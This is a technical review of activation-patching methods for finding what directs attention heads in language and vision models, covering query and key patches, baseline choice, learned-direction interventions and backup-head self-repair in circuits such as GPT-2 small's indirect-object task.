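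To test the connection between the groups, the researchers patched the binding heads' outputs but held the gaze heads' queries at their base values. Unlike path patching, which lets an upstream change reach only the chosen query, this test blocks the change only at the chosen queries. The model returned to its base answer in 98.4 percent of cases. When the researchers held the queries of random heads instead, the transferred location still changed the answer in 86.5 percent. The location therefore affects the answer mainly through the gaze heads' queries.

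Choosing heads by their attention alone worked less well. An earlier study had ranked heads by how much they attended to the part of an image the model was describing. Patching the queries of the top 100 heads in that ranking redirected the answer in 64.2 percent of cases, a lower rate than for the 32 heads the researchers had chosen by patching.

A key patch also showed that when the model has to list the letters of several matching panels, it keeps its place through the binding heads, which match the last letter written against the image. In a list with two letters already written, the researchers patched these heads at the second letter, giving them the keys from an image where that letter was one panel further to the right. The model then skipped the next matching panel in 84.2 percent of cases, and never did so when they patched random heads instead.

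### Able to steer, but not always needed

When the researchers blocked the relay heads from attending to the text at the colon, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8 percent of cases. Blocking random heads in the same way left 99.8 percent of correct answers intact. The relay heads are therefore necessary for this task in the 8B model.

The results for the other groups were different. At the shape's name, blocking the binding heads and two related heads from attending to the image left 84.9 percent of answers intact. At the colon, blocking the gaze heads from attending to the image left 88.2 percent intact. The letter can also pass from the image to the tokens between the shape's name and the colon, and from them to the colon. Blocking this route as well as the gaze heads left only 2.6 percent of answers intact. So a query patch can show that certain heads can redirect the answer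 even if the model can produce the answer without them.

The researchers repeated the search for heads in three other sizes of the model:

| Test | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query patch transfers the request | 37.5% | 59.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Key patch transfers the layout | 71.0% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| Both patches transfer the location | 84.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Answers kept after blocking the relay heads | 3.0% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 100.0% |

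The division between queries and keys appears at every model size, although the query patch is weak in the smallest model. The need for the relay heads does not carry over to the largest model, 32B, where blocking them changed no answers, even though patching the values they read still redirected 84.0 percent of answers. The list test also gave a weaker result in that model, with the key patch on the binding heads working in only 23.0 percent of cases.

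Gandikota and colleagues also tested five models from other families, but only by replacing whole residual vectors or blocking attention. They found a similar sequence of steps in most of the models. These tests don't show whether queries or keys determined where the heads attended.

### A selection rule that moves between prompts

A query can also carry a more general rule. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-70B, an 80-layer language model, selects an item from a list. One prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, asks for the fruit, and ends with "Answer:".

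The researchers recorded queries at the end of such a prompt and inserted them into a run that requested a vehicle from a different list, which also contained a fruit. Heads that had attended to the vehicle now attended to the fruit, although that fruit had not appeared in the source prompt. The patch succeeded in 80 percent of cases even when the source list contained no fruit, so the query did not just encode the source prompt's answer.

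Patching a single head often wasn't enough to change the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask, a set of on-off switches over all the heads, to find a small group whose patched queries together favoured the intended item. The group contained 79 heads, fewer than 2 percent of the total. In 512 test cases, patching their queries made the intended item the most likely of the listed items 86.3 percent of the time. Patching the same number of random heads never did. Gandikota and colleagues used a stricter measure, which required the predicted letter to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary.

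The heads were found using a task about types of object, but patching their queries also worked for some other rules. It succeeded in 83.6 percent of cases for people's professions, 57.6 percent for the country of a landmark and 50.4 percent for nationality. It succeeded in only 4.1 percent for rhymes, so these queries seem to carry rules about meaning rather than sound.

The rules can also be combined. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model select an item that was either one in 65 percent of cases. This fits the formula for the attention score:

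(q_fruit + q_vehicle) · k = q_fruit · k + q_vehicle · k

A key that matches either query strongly can get a high score from the sum.

Another experiment tested the keys. After inserting the query for "fruit", the researchers swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item in the same list, leaving their values in place. The model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3 percent). The heads had attended to the position that now held the key matching "fruit" and retrieved the unrelated item's value from it.

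Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these heads. They restricted the final position's attention in only these heads to a marker at the start of the text. On examples that the intact model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 22.5 percent, compared with 99.6 percent when they restricted random heads instead. But when the task was to count the matching items, restricting the heads selected for counting left accuracy at 89.8 percent, so the model evidently depends much less on this mechanism to count.

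### When the question comes before the list

Putting the question before the list reduced the success of the query patch to almost zero. Without the patch, the model was 99.3 percent accurate in both orders, but it used a different method when the question came first, because each item could then attend to the question.

Sharma and colleagues proposed that the model checks whether each item matches as it reads, and records the result at that item's position. To test this, they replaced the vectors at every item with vectors for the same item from a text that asked no question. Accuracy fell to 46.1 percent when the question came first, but stayed at 96.1 percent when the question came last.

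They then planted a false match by replacing each item's vectors with those from a run on the same list with a different question, chosen so that only one item matched the question in its source run. They also replaced the vectors at the final two positions, in one layer, with those from a run with yet another question. When they did this in the early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the item with the planted match and followed neither the original question nor the transferred one.

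As with "Mary" and "John", the order of the text limits what information each position can hold. When the question comes first, the model can store the record of a match at the item itself, and a later head could attend to it through the item's key. But the experiment replaced whole vectors, so testing whether the record directs attention would require patching only the keys.

Queries from prompts with the question first still worked in 39.8 percent of cases when the researchers inserted them into prompts with the question last. The model encoded the rule in both orders but relied on it more when the question came last.

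### Finding an item by its order

A query can also specify an item's place in a sequence. In work on how language models track beliefs, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues describe lookback mechanisms, in which the model marks entities with a code for their order of appearance. A later attention step uses this code to find the relevant entity. Gandikota and colleagues contrast this with filter heads, which find items by their content.

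The residual vector at the end of a prompt can carry information about both the rule for choosing an item and the answer's place in the list. When Sharma and colleagues transferred this whole vector from a source prompt, the item that satisfied the source's rule gained the most. The item in the same place as the source's answer also gained, but less. For their query patches, they averaged queries from versions of the source prompt with the answer in different places, which removed some of the information about order and slightly improved the results.

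In an earlier study from 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues examined how Chinchilla, a large language model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. According to Sharma and colleagues, the study identified heads that attend to the letter of the correct option and encode that option's position among the choices.

This could explain part of what the attribution graph for the question about the end of World War II leaves out. A query for "the second option" would be enough to direct a head to "(B)", but it wouldn't explain how the model identified the second option as correct. Explaining that would require tracing the query back to its senders.

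### Transferring a pattern or an output

Another way to separate targeting from copying is to transfer a head's attention pattern in one test and its output in another. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, did this in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. One of their models learned to follow arrows between the nodes of a graph.

Suppose a head in the source run reads the arrow from C to D, so the answer is D. In the base run, the model is at A and the graph contains arrows from A to B and from C to E, so the answer is B. Imposing the source's attention pattern on the base run should make the head read the arrow from C to E and produce E, whereas transferring the head's output should produce D.

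The pattern patch produced E in 77.8 percent of cases, and the output patch produced D in 80.9 percent. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model they had lightly fine-tuned to follow a letter passed from person to person, and the figures were 71.1 and 93.8 percent. E is useful evidence because neither run produces it without a patch. It appears only if the source run determines where the head looks and the base run supplies the information there.

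They also trained linear maps that change the vectors entering a loop so that the graph model advances either one step or two. To see how the maps work, they swapped the second layer's attention patterns between one-step and two-step runs. Inserting the two-step patterns into the one-step run raised its share of two-step answers from 0.1 to 65.9 percent. The reverse swap raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5 to 78.5 percent. A large part of the maps' effect therefore came from changing which positions the heads attended to.

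A similar map raised the number of questions Ouro answered correctly from 0 to 251, out of 256 that required eight transfers. Imposing only the resulting attention patterns on the unmodified run gave 248 correct answers, while transferring only the values gave none. But the maps change the vectors at every position, so the patterns may have changed because of changes to the queries, the keys or both.

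### Changing one component of a query

In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of squares and process each square much like a token. In certain heads, squares on one person usually attend to the same region, while squares on another person attend elsewhere. To find out what in the query selects the region, the researchers edited only part of the query.

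They focused on a head in layer 10 of DINOv2, a vision model with 12 layers. For each position on a 14-by-14 grid, they averaged the head's keys over 102 images. They then described the average key as a function of its row r and column c:

average key(r, c) ≈ b₀ + r b₁ + c b₂ + r² b₃ + c² b₄ + rc b₅

Each b is a vector with 64 entries. A query's dot product with b₀ is the same for every position, so it cancels in the softmax. The dot products with the other five vectors determine how the score varies across the image. The squared terms let a query favour a region in the middle of the image or on one side. Sabri and colleagues call these five dot products the query's spatial request.

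In 215 photographs, the experiment changed the query of a square on one person so that its five spatial numbers matched those of a square on another person. The smallest change that did this averaged 60 percent of the query's length. As a control, the experiment made random changes of the same size that left the five numbers unaltered.

The measure was the attention to the second person minus the attention to the first. The swap raised this difference from −0.50 to +0.22, while the control left it at −0.49. A large change to the query therefore had almost no effect unless it changed the query's match with the spatial part of the keys. The average position of the attention moved by 3.68 squares, close to the 3.81 predicted from the five numbers alone. Applying half of the edit raised the difference only to −0.21, so the effect also depended on the size of the change.

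The keys also contain information about the particular image, and the edited query interacts with that too, so Sabri and colleagues do not claim that the spatial score is the only cause of the shift. Their result establishes that a component of the query controls the shift, but it is less certain what information in the keys that component matches.

The edit had much less effect in later layers. The difference moved from −0.36 to −0.25 in a selected head in layer 11, and from −0.28 to −0.24 in one in layer 12. Both heads continued to favour the first person. The researchers had edited only one query in one head, so other heads could still supply information about the original person. They conclude that the edit controls where that head attends, not an identity carried through the whole network.

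The swap also reversed the selected head's preference in six of seven other models of similar size. In the seventh, an image classifier, the swap moved the difference only from −0.15 to −0.06, though it did reverse another head's preference. In SigLIP, one of the six, the five numbers did not predict how far the attention would move. Its selected head sent about a third of each square's attention to a single square, an attention sink.

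### Designed comparisons and natural inputs

All four groups designed their replacements so that a change in targeting would produce a recognisable result. Gandikota and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues looked for a particular answer, while Sabri and colleagues looked for a shift of attention towards a particular person. The groups also compared the chosen heads or edits with controls, which makes it unlikely that general disruption caused the effects.

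Most of the tasks that connect where a head attends to the model's answer are synthetic. Gandikota and colleagues drew the shapes and letters, Sharma and colleagues filled templates with lists of items, and Wu and colleagues generated graphs and sets of rules. But when Gandikota and colleagues removed the panels and scattered the shapes across a blank canvas, patching the queries of Qwen3-VL's gaze heads still redirected the answer in 90.0 percent of cases. The mechanism therefore does not depend on a row of separate panels.

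Sabri and colleagues used natural photographs, but they measured attention inside an image model, not answers to questions. Gandikota and colleagues used a knockout to test a model's answers about photographs. After the model had named an object, they blocked attention from the next comma to that object, and the model named it again in 79.6 percent of cases. This shows that the model uses this attention to avoid repetition on natural images, but the knockout doesn't separate the effect of the query from that of the keys.

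## How much does the answer depend on the baseline?

A patch can reveal only what differs between the base and source prompts. Gandikota and colleagues could tell a transferred request from a transferred layout because they varied both. But the two questions in a pair both asked for a letter, so a patch between them could not show what makes the model look for letters. Patching a component that supplies such shared information can have no measurable effect, even when the component is essential to where a head attends.

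In the log-odds formula, a query patch shifts attention only through the difference between the two queries. If they are equal, the shift is zero, however much the head depends on its query. Suppose the query is (3, 0.2) in the base prompt and (3, −0.2) in the source prompt, and the key at "Mary" minus the key at "John" is (1, 1). If we leave out the division by √d, the first entry of the base query contributes 3 to the log-odds and the second contributes 0.2. The patch lowers the log-odds from 3.2 to 2.8, and the weight on "Mary" from 0.96 to 0.94 if the head attends only to the two names. The effect is small because the first entry, which contributes most of the log-odds, is the same in both prompts.

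### Two null results in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found no earlier head that acts through the queries of the S-Inhibition Heads, perhaps because these queries depend on context that the original and baseline prompts share. All 15 of their sentence templates end in "to", so the last word is the same in every prompt they could have compared.

That explanation is an inference, but one could test it with a source prompt of the same length that does not lead up to a name, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon had a drink and". The experimenter would copy the S-Inhibition Heads' whole queries from the last word of this prompt to END in the original sentence. If the heads then attended less to the second "John", their queries would matter after all.

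Shared context is a weaker explanation for the similar null result on the Induction Heads' queries, because those queries come from the second "John" and the source prompts have another name in that position. But the test left the token's own vector unchanged, so the query could still get the name from that vector. The result shows only that no single earlier head contributes much to the query on these prompts.

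### When the target is the same in every example

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. The score, the total probability of the later years minus the total probability of the others, averaged 81.7 percent. Several heads at the end of the sentence attend to "32" and pass it to MLPs that raise the probability of later years.

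The source prompts used "01" as the last two digits of the start year. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, so its influence is easy to see. This works well for testing what information the heads carry, but it is of limited use for testing which positions they attend to.

When Hanna and colleagues patched the queries and keys, performance fell by 15 percent relative to the circuit they had already identified. Patching the values disrupted the circuit entirely. They had expected to be able to ignore the queries and keys because they thought the heads would attend to the start year in every example. They explain that the strength of the attention varies with the year and is rather low at 01.

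The 15 percent reflects only part of the importance of the queries and keys. Both prompts have a start year in the same place and end in the same "17", so whatever makes the heads attend to a year rather than to "war" is probably present in both runs. The patch therefore measures only how their attention depends on which start year the prompt contains. A source year that attracts more attention than 01 might also have given a different figure.

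Their test of the full circuit doesn't fill this gap, because the heads' queries received the original input throughout. The test preserved a score of 71.5 percent, which supports the proposed routes into the keys and values but not an explanation of the queries.

### The same heads with different source prompts

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the source prompt to find out what the S-Inhibition Heads write. They distinguished a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, from a position signal, which indicates where that name first occurred. They replaced the outputs of all four heads and let the rest of the model recompute.

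The table shows their changes applied to the running example. An inverted token signal identifies "Mary" as the repeated name, and an inverted position signal points to the position of "Mary" in the base prompt.

| Source prompt | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave (unchanged) | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Peter … Peter gave | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
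| John and Mary … Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Peter and Anna … Peter gave | inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The fitted values come from a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one. Token is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. Inverting the position signal should therefore lower the logit difference by 4.62, and the measured drops are 4.54, 4.41 and 4.93. Inverting the token signal should lower it by 1.98, and the measured drops are 1.78 and 2.17. The two effects are nearly additive, and inverting position lowers the logit difference more than twice as much as inverting the token.

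Wang and colleagues report that the fit's average error is 7 percent of the original logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the fitted ones, by 0.28 on average, so a small part of the preference for "Mary" may depend on neither signal.

Every row uses the same base prompt and patches the same heads, but the heads' estimated importance changes greatly with the baseline. With random names in the original positions, the patch removes 1.10 of the logit difference, less than a third. With both signals inverted, it removes 6.71, nearly twice the original difference. In that case the Name Movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, so the patch redirects their attention and changes the answer. The logit differences may also include effects through other paths, because Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' whole outputs instead of patching only the path into the Name Movers'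 queries.

The source prompt mattered even more for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, which supply the information that the S-Inhibition Heads copy. Patching their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88 percent of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching their outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8 percent of that drop, so an experimenter who changed only the name would have almost completely missed these heads' role.

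A null result can be informative when the experimenter knows exactly what the source prompt changed. Wang and colleagues also patched in the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings, which moved both occurrences of the subject but kept the distance between them. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it. This suggests that the position signal does not depend on absolute position, and they expect it to consist mostly of the distance between the two occurrences.

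### Zeros, averages and other prompts

Replacing an activation with zeros avoids the problem of shared information, but a zero query gives every position a score of zero, so the head attends evenly to everything it can read. In the two-entry example, this lowers the weight on "Mary" to 0.5, compared with 0.94 for the source prompt.

A zero key gives a position a score of zero instead of hiding it, and that score may be higher than the other positions' scores. If the only two other positions have scores of −3 and −4, the position with the zero key receives a weight of 0.94. Zeroing a key can therefore increase attention to a token that had received little, whereas a knockout cannot increase attention to the position it blocks.

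An average depends on which texts the experimenter includes. In the two-entry example, the average query is (3, 0), which gives "Mary" a weight of 0.95 and hides the importance of the shared entry, just as the source prompt does. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name sentences because an average over the ordinary sentences would have kept the information that a name occurs twice. They also averaged within each template separately to preserve the grammar. Their averages therefore remove information about repetition but keep whatever "gave a drink to" contributes to a query.

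Another approach was to add random noise to the vectors of important words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with token replacement on the indirect-object task. They corrupted the second "John" by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", and then restored the normal output of one head at a time. Using the probability of the right answer as their metric, they identified three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and neither of the Duplicate Token Heads with token replacement, and two S-Inhibition Heads and one Duplicate Token Head with noise.

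Noise also made head 0.10 appear harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, but this attention largely disappeared under noise. Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommended token replacement.

More recent studies sometimes test several baselines. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments and repeated them with averages over altered prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) used two kinds of source prompt for multiple-choice questions, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. But researchers often don't state the replacement value, the metric or the reference texts explicitly, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in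 MambaVision* (2026) points out.

### Patching information in or taking it out

Patching (adding information from a source prompt) and ablation (removing a component's contribution) can give unrelated results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified model with a single block. The effect of a patch depends on how a component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on its contribution on the input being run.

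The same arithmetic applies to the log-odds of attention when the keys are fixed and the senders' contributions to the query add up:

| Sender's contribution in base | Contribution in source | Change from patching | Change from removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

Patching a sender that contributes equally in both prompts has no effect, even if the head depends on it. If the sender contributes only in the source prompt, removing it from the base run does nothing, but patching it in can redirect the head. If its contribution flips sign between the prompts, patching has twice the effect of removal. This is why inverting both signals in the S-Inhibition Heads could lower the logit difference by more than its original value.

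A query that has to match a key behaves like the AND gate that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. If the base run has neither the matching query nor the matching key, patching in only one of them may not restore the attention.

An experimenter who has no suitable pair of prompts may have to use removal instead. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score answers, offers zero ablation for this case but warns that the method inherently produces unusual activations.

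### Attention that neither prompt produces

Even a patch from a real prompt creates a mixture that the model might never compute by itself. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole vectors at two words of a movie review with those from a review with the opposite sentiment. In Pythia-410m, a small language model, this moved the answer about 120 percent as far as switching the entire prompt did.

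The problem is greater when an experimenter uses training to choose which part of a vector to copy. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a direction d and adds (d · Δ)d to the base vector, where Δ is the source vector minus the base vector. The direction is usually trained to make the model give the source prompt's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that such a direction can raise attention to a position even if copying the whole vector leaves that attention unchanged.

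To see how, let a be the direction in which a change to the vector at that position raises a later head's attention score most steeply. For small changes,

score change from copying the whole vector = a · Δ

score change from copying along d = (a · d)(d · Δ)

Suppose Δ is (2, 0) and a is (0, 4). The prompts differ only in the first entry, and the head's score depends only on the second, so copying the whole vector doesn't change the score. Let d point halfway between Δ and a, at (1, 1)/√2. Copying along d changes the base vector by (1, 1) and raises the score by 4, which would raise an attention weight of 0.05 to 0.74. The patch changes the second entry, even though it is identical in both prompts, and so produces attention that neither prompt would produce.

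The proof uses a first-order approximation and covers the first layer that reads the patched vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured the effect in trained models. In one example, they gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole vector moved the answer 9 percent as far as switching the prompt did, while a learned direction moved it 86 percent as far. Freezing all later attention patterns reduced the learned direction's effect to 9 percent. Attention to the verb rose mainly in later layers, so the example doesn't directly confirm the result for the first layer.

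Tanyel and Ayvaz compared intervening on a learned direction with copying the whole vector in six small models, at 18,221 combinations of a layer and a region of the sentence. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. Freezing the attention patterns removed 58 percent of the learned direction's total excess effect, but only 10 percent of the total effect of copying the whole vector. Much of the excess therefore came from changes in attention that copying the whole vector did not produce.

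When the researchers instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole vector, its effect ended up close to that target. The excess therefore depends largely on the training objective, and a larger effect is not by itself better evidence about the model. But the comparison measures only the size of an effect, and a direction that matches the effect of copying the whole vector may still represent the wrong information.

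### Moving a rule or moving its context

A patch from another prompt may also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the information being studied. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested this in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

Five heads in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to have a clear role in adding and subtracting times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. A simple classifier could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the most important head's normal output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82 percent of the effect of removing it.

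Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Output from a control prompt that required the same computation as the subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the patch had transferred broad context rather than an instruction to add.

None of the heads tested in this way transferred a computation cleanly, but the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable state. In Qwen, adding a direction known to carry a task raised success from 26.7 to 80.0 percent when the prompt left the task open, but it never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The method can therefore detect some transferable states, but Quirke does not conclude that the tested heads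 lack one.

These patches replaced heads' outputs, so they don't show what directs the heads' attention. Sharma and colleagues transferred a selection rule between prompts, but patched the queries of many heads together in a much larger model. Quirke's control would still be useful for a query patch, because if a query from a differently worded prompt with the same request shifts attention as much as a query from a prompt with a new request, the shift isn't evidence that the query carries the request.

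### Controls for a query or key patch

For a test to be credible, researchers must give both prompts in full and say what the prompts share. The table lists further controls for an experiment on whether the Name Movers' query carries the position of the first "John". For each control, researchers should report the attention pattern as well as the model's answer.

| Control | What to do | What it checks |
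|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | Insert the query from an identical run | Whether the patch itself introduces an error |
| Same information | Use other names but keep the repeated name in the same place | Whether a change of context is enough to shift attention |
| Different information | Change the repeated name and its position separately | Which difference between the prompts matters |
| Random change | Add a random vector as long as the change in the query | Whether any change of that size has a similar effect |
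| Whole query | Compare a partial or learned edit with replacing the whole query | Whether the edit exceeds what the source query can do |
| Reverse patch | Insert the original query into the altered prompt | Whether the query can also restore the original targeting |
| Other baseline | Repeat with an average over stated texts | Whether the conclusion depends on one source prompt |

When a test edits the residual stream, Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend repeating it with later attention patterns frozen, to show how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

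A null result also needs a positive control. For the S-Inhibition Heads' queries, this could be a source prompt that clearly moves the heads' attention away from the second "John" when the whole query is patched in. If patching individual senders with that prompt still had no effect, shared context could no longer explain the null result.

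## Do backup heads hide the effect?

A patch can fail to change the answer even when the two prompts differ in exactly the right way, because later heads may compensate. Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small. When they disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though these heads copy "Mary" to the output.

With the Name Movers still disabled, they repeated their search for heads that write directly to the answer. They found eight heads outside the known groups, each with an effect of more than 2 percent, and named them the Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy much as the Name Movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second.

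Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have changed their output in response to the knockout, because they run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues ranked heads by their effect after the knockout rather than by how much that effect had grown.

Part of the recovery came from heads 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the logit of the name they attend to. After the knockout, their effect against "Mary" weakened in 11.10 and reversed in 10.7.

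With so many substitutes, a patch could turn a Name Mover away from "Mary" and still barely change the answer.

### A common effect with several causes

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after ablating whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

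self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it restored more than removing the head took away, so the model did better without the head.

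Some of this recovery comes from the final normalisation step and doesn't require any other head or neuron to react. This step divides the residual vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the step divides by a smaller number and enlarges whatever remains. A 2 percent enlargement would raise a logit difference of 3.56 by 0.07. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also found neurons in late MLPs that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is removed.

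Nobody has established why models self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favours models that still work without them. But Rushing and Nanda describe self-repair as a possible by-product of other mechanisms, and the normalisation effect would occur even in a model trained without dropout.

They also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. If so, compensation is a smaller problem for the key-side tests on those heads than for tests on heads that write the answer.

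### How compensation runs through attention

In the Mary and John sentence, a change to what the Name Movers write at END can't reach the keys and values at "Mary" and "John". Only the query of a later head at END can change what that head copies from the names, so the head compensates for the Name Movers by changing how much it attends to each name.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens in head 10.7. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's query therefore depends on what earlier parts of the model predict. In a test using only the weights, the query for a predicted token matched that token's key better than any other token's key for 95.72 percent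 of the vocabulary.

In the indirect-object task, the Name Movers write the prediction "Mary" at END, and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and suppress it. McDougall and colleagues tested whether this attention depends on the Name Movers. They replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the Name Movers, using activations from sentences with three different names. The average attention to "Mary" minus the attention to the first "John" fell to 0.08 in head 10.7 and to 0.0006 in head 11.10, so the heads' extra attention to "Mary" had come almost entirely from the Name Movers.

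The backup heads respond in the opposite direction, attending less to a name that the Name Movers have copied. Removing the Name Movers therefore lets the backup heads attend to that name more. McDougall and colleagues tested this by combining the Name Movers' OV circuits with the later heads' QK circuits and checking the result on 141 names.

Suppose the S-Inhibition Heads add 2 to a backup head's log-odds of attending to "Mary" over "John", and the Name Movers' output subtracts 2. The backup head then attends equally to both names. If full attention to "Mary" would add 4 to the logit difference and full attention to "John" would subtract 4, the head adds nothing. Without the Name Movers' output, its log-odds rise to 2, its attention weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and it adds about 3.05.

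McDougall and colleagues also measured how much each later head's direct contribution rose after they ablated the Name Movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total rise, so copy suppression explains a large part, but less than half, of the self-repair in this task.

It is less clear which part of the Name Movers' output controls the backup heads. Each token has a direction in the residual stream that raises its logit, and the Name Movers write along the direction for "Mary". To test whether this part matters, McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the output of the Name Movers and head 10.7, but only in the input to the later heads' queries. This made little difference to most backup heads, so something else in the output must suppress them.

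The Name Movers' prediction only partly determines where the negative heads attend. McDougall and colleagues split up the attention score that makes head 10.7 attend more to "Mary" than to "John", and found that the part of the Name Movers' output outside the "Mary" direction contributed slightly more than the part along it. They don't know what the part outside that direction represents.

When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers read, the backup heads began to copy names too, so they can respond to the signals that the Name Movers normally use. This fits the idea that a shared signal prompts both groups to copy a name, and that the Name Movers' output signals to the backup heads that a name has already been supplied. But the swap also removed everything that the layers in between had written, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Name Movers'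 output.

### Which measurements compensation can distort

Path patching holds the other heads fixed only while it computes the receiving head's altered query, so later heads can still change in the final pass. If the new query turns a Name Mover away from "Mary", the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads may attend to it more. The measured change in the logit difference includes these changes, so it can be much smaller than the change in the Name Mover's own output.

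Backup heads in later layers cannot change the receiving head's attention pattern, because the model computes that pattern before they run. Wang and colleagues measured the Name Movers' attention directly, so their finding that the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers does not depend on how later heads responded.

Head 10.0 shows that the type of patch matters too. It is a Name Mover that runs after 9.6 and 9.9, so it can read their outputs. Replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' whole outputs therefore affects 10.0 both directly and through the resulting changes in 9.6 and 9.9. Path patching into all three Name Movers' queries avoids the indirect effect, because 9.6 and 9.9 keep their base outputs while the model computes 10.0's new query.

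Compensation could also help explain why Wang and colleagues found no head that acts through the S-Inhibition Heads' queries, because their test measured changes in the model's answer. But patches into the same heads' keys and values did change the answer. Later heads would have to compensate for the effect of the queries much more completely than for the effects of the keys and values, so this explanation is less convincing than shared context between the prompts.

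Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair does limited harm to the search for important components. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair removes much of their measured effect. Borderline components are at greater risk of being missed if later heads happen to compensate for them more than for others.

### When several senders do the same job

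Even measuring the receiving head's attention pattern can miss a cause if several senders supply the same information. Suppose four heads each add 2 to the log-odds of "Mary" over "John", for a total of 8. Removing one leaves log-odds of 6, and the attention weight on "Mary" falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. Removing all four lowers it to 0.5.

The scores before the softmax would still show each sender's effect here, but not when the overlap arises before the query. For example, an MLP between the senders and the receiver might act as an OR gate, writing the same signal whenever at least one of two heads is active. The query would then change only if both heads were patched.

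The remedy is joint patching, which means changing several senders in the same run. Wang and colleagues patched the four S-Inhibition Heads together when they measured the Name Movers' attention. They already had a short list because each of the four also had an effect by itself. Without such a list, it is hard to choose which senders to patch together, because 20 heads have more than a million possible combinations, compared with 15 for four heads.

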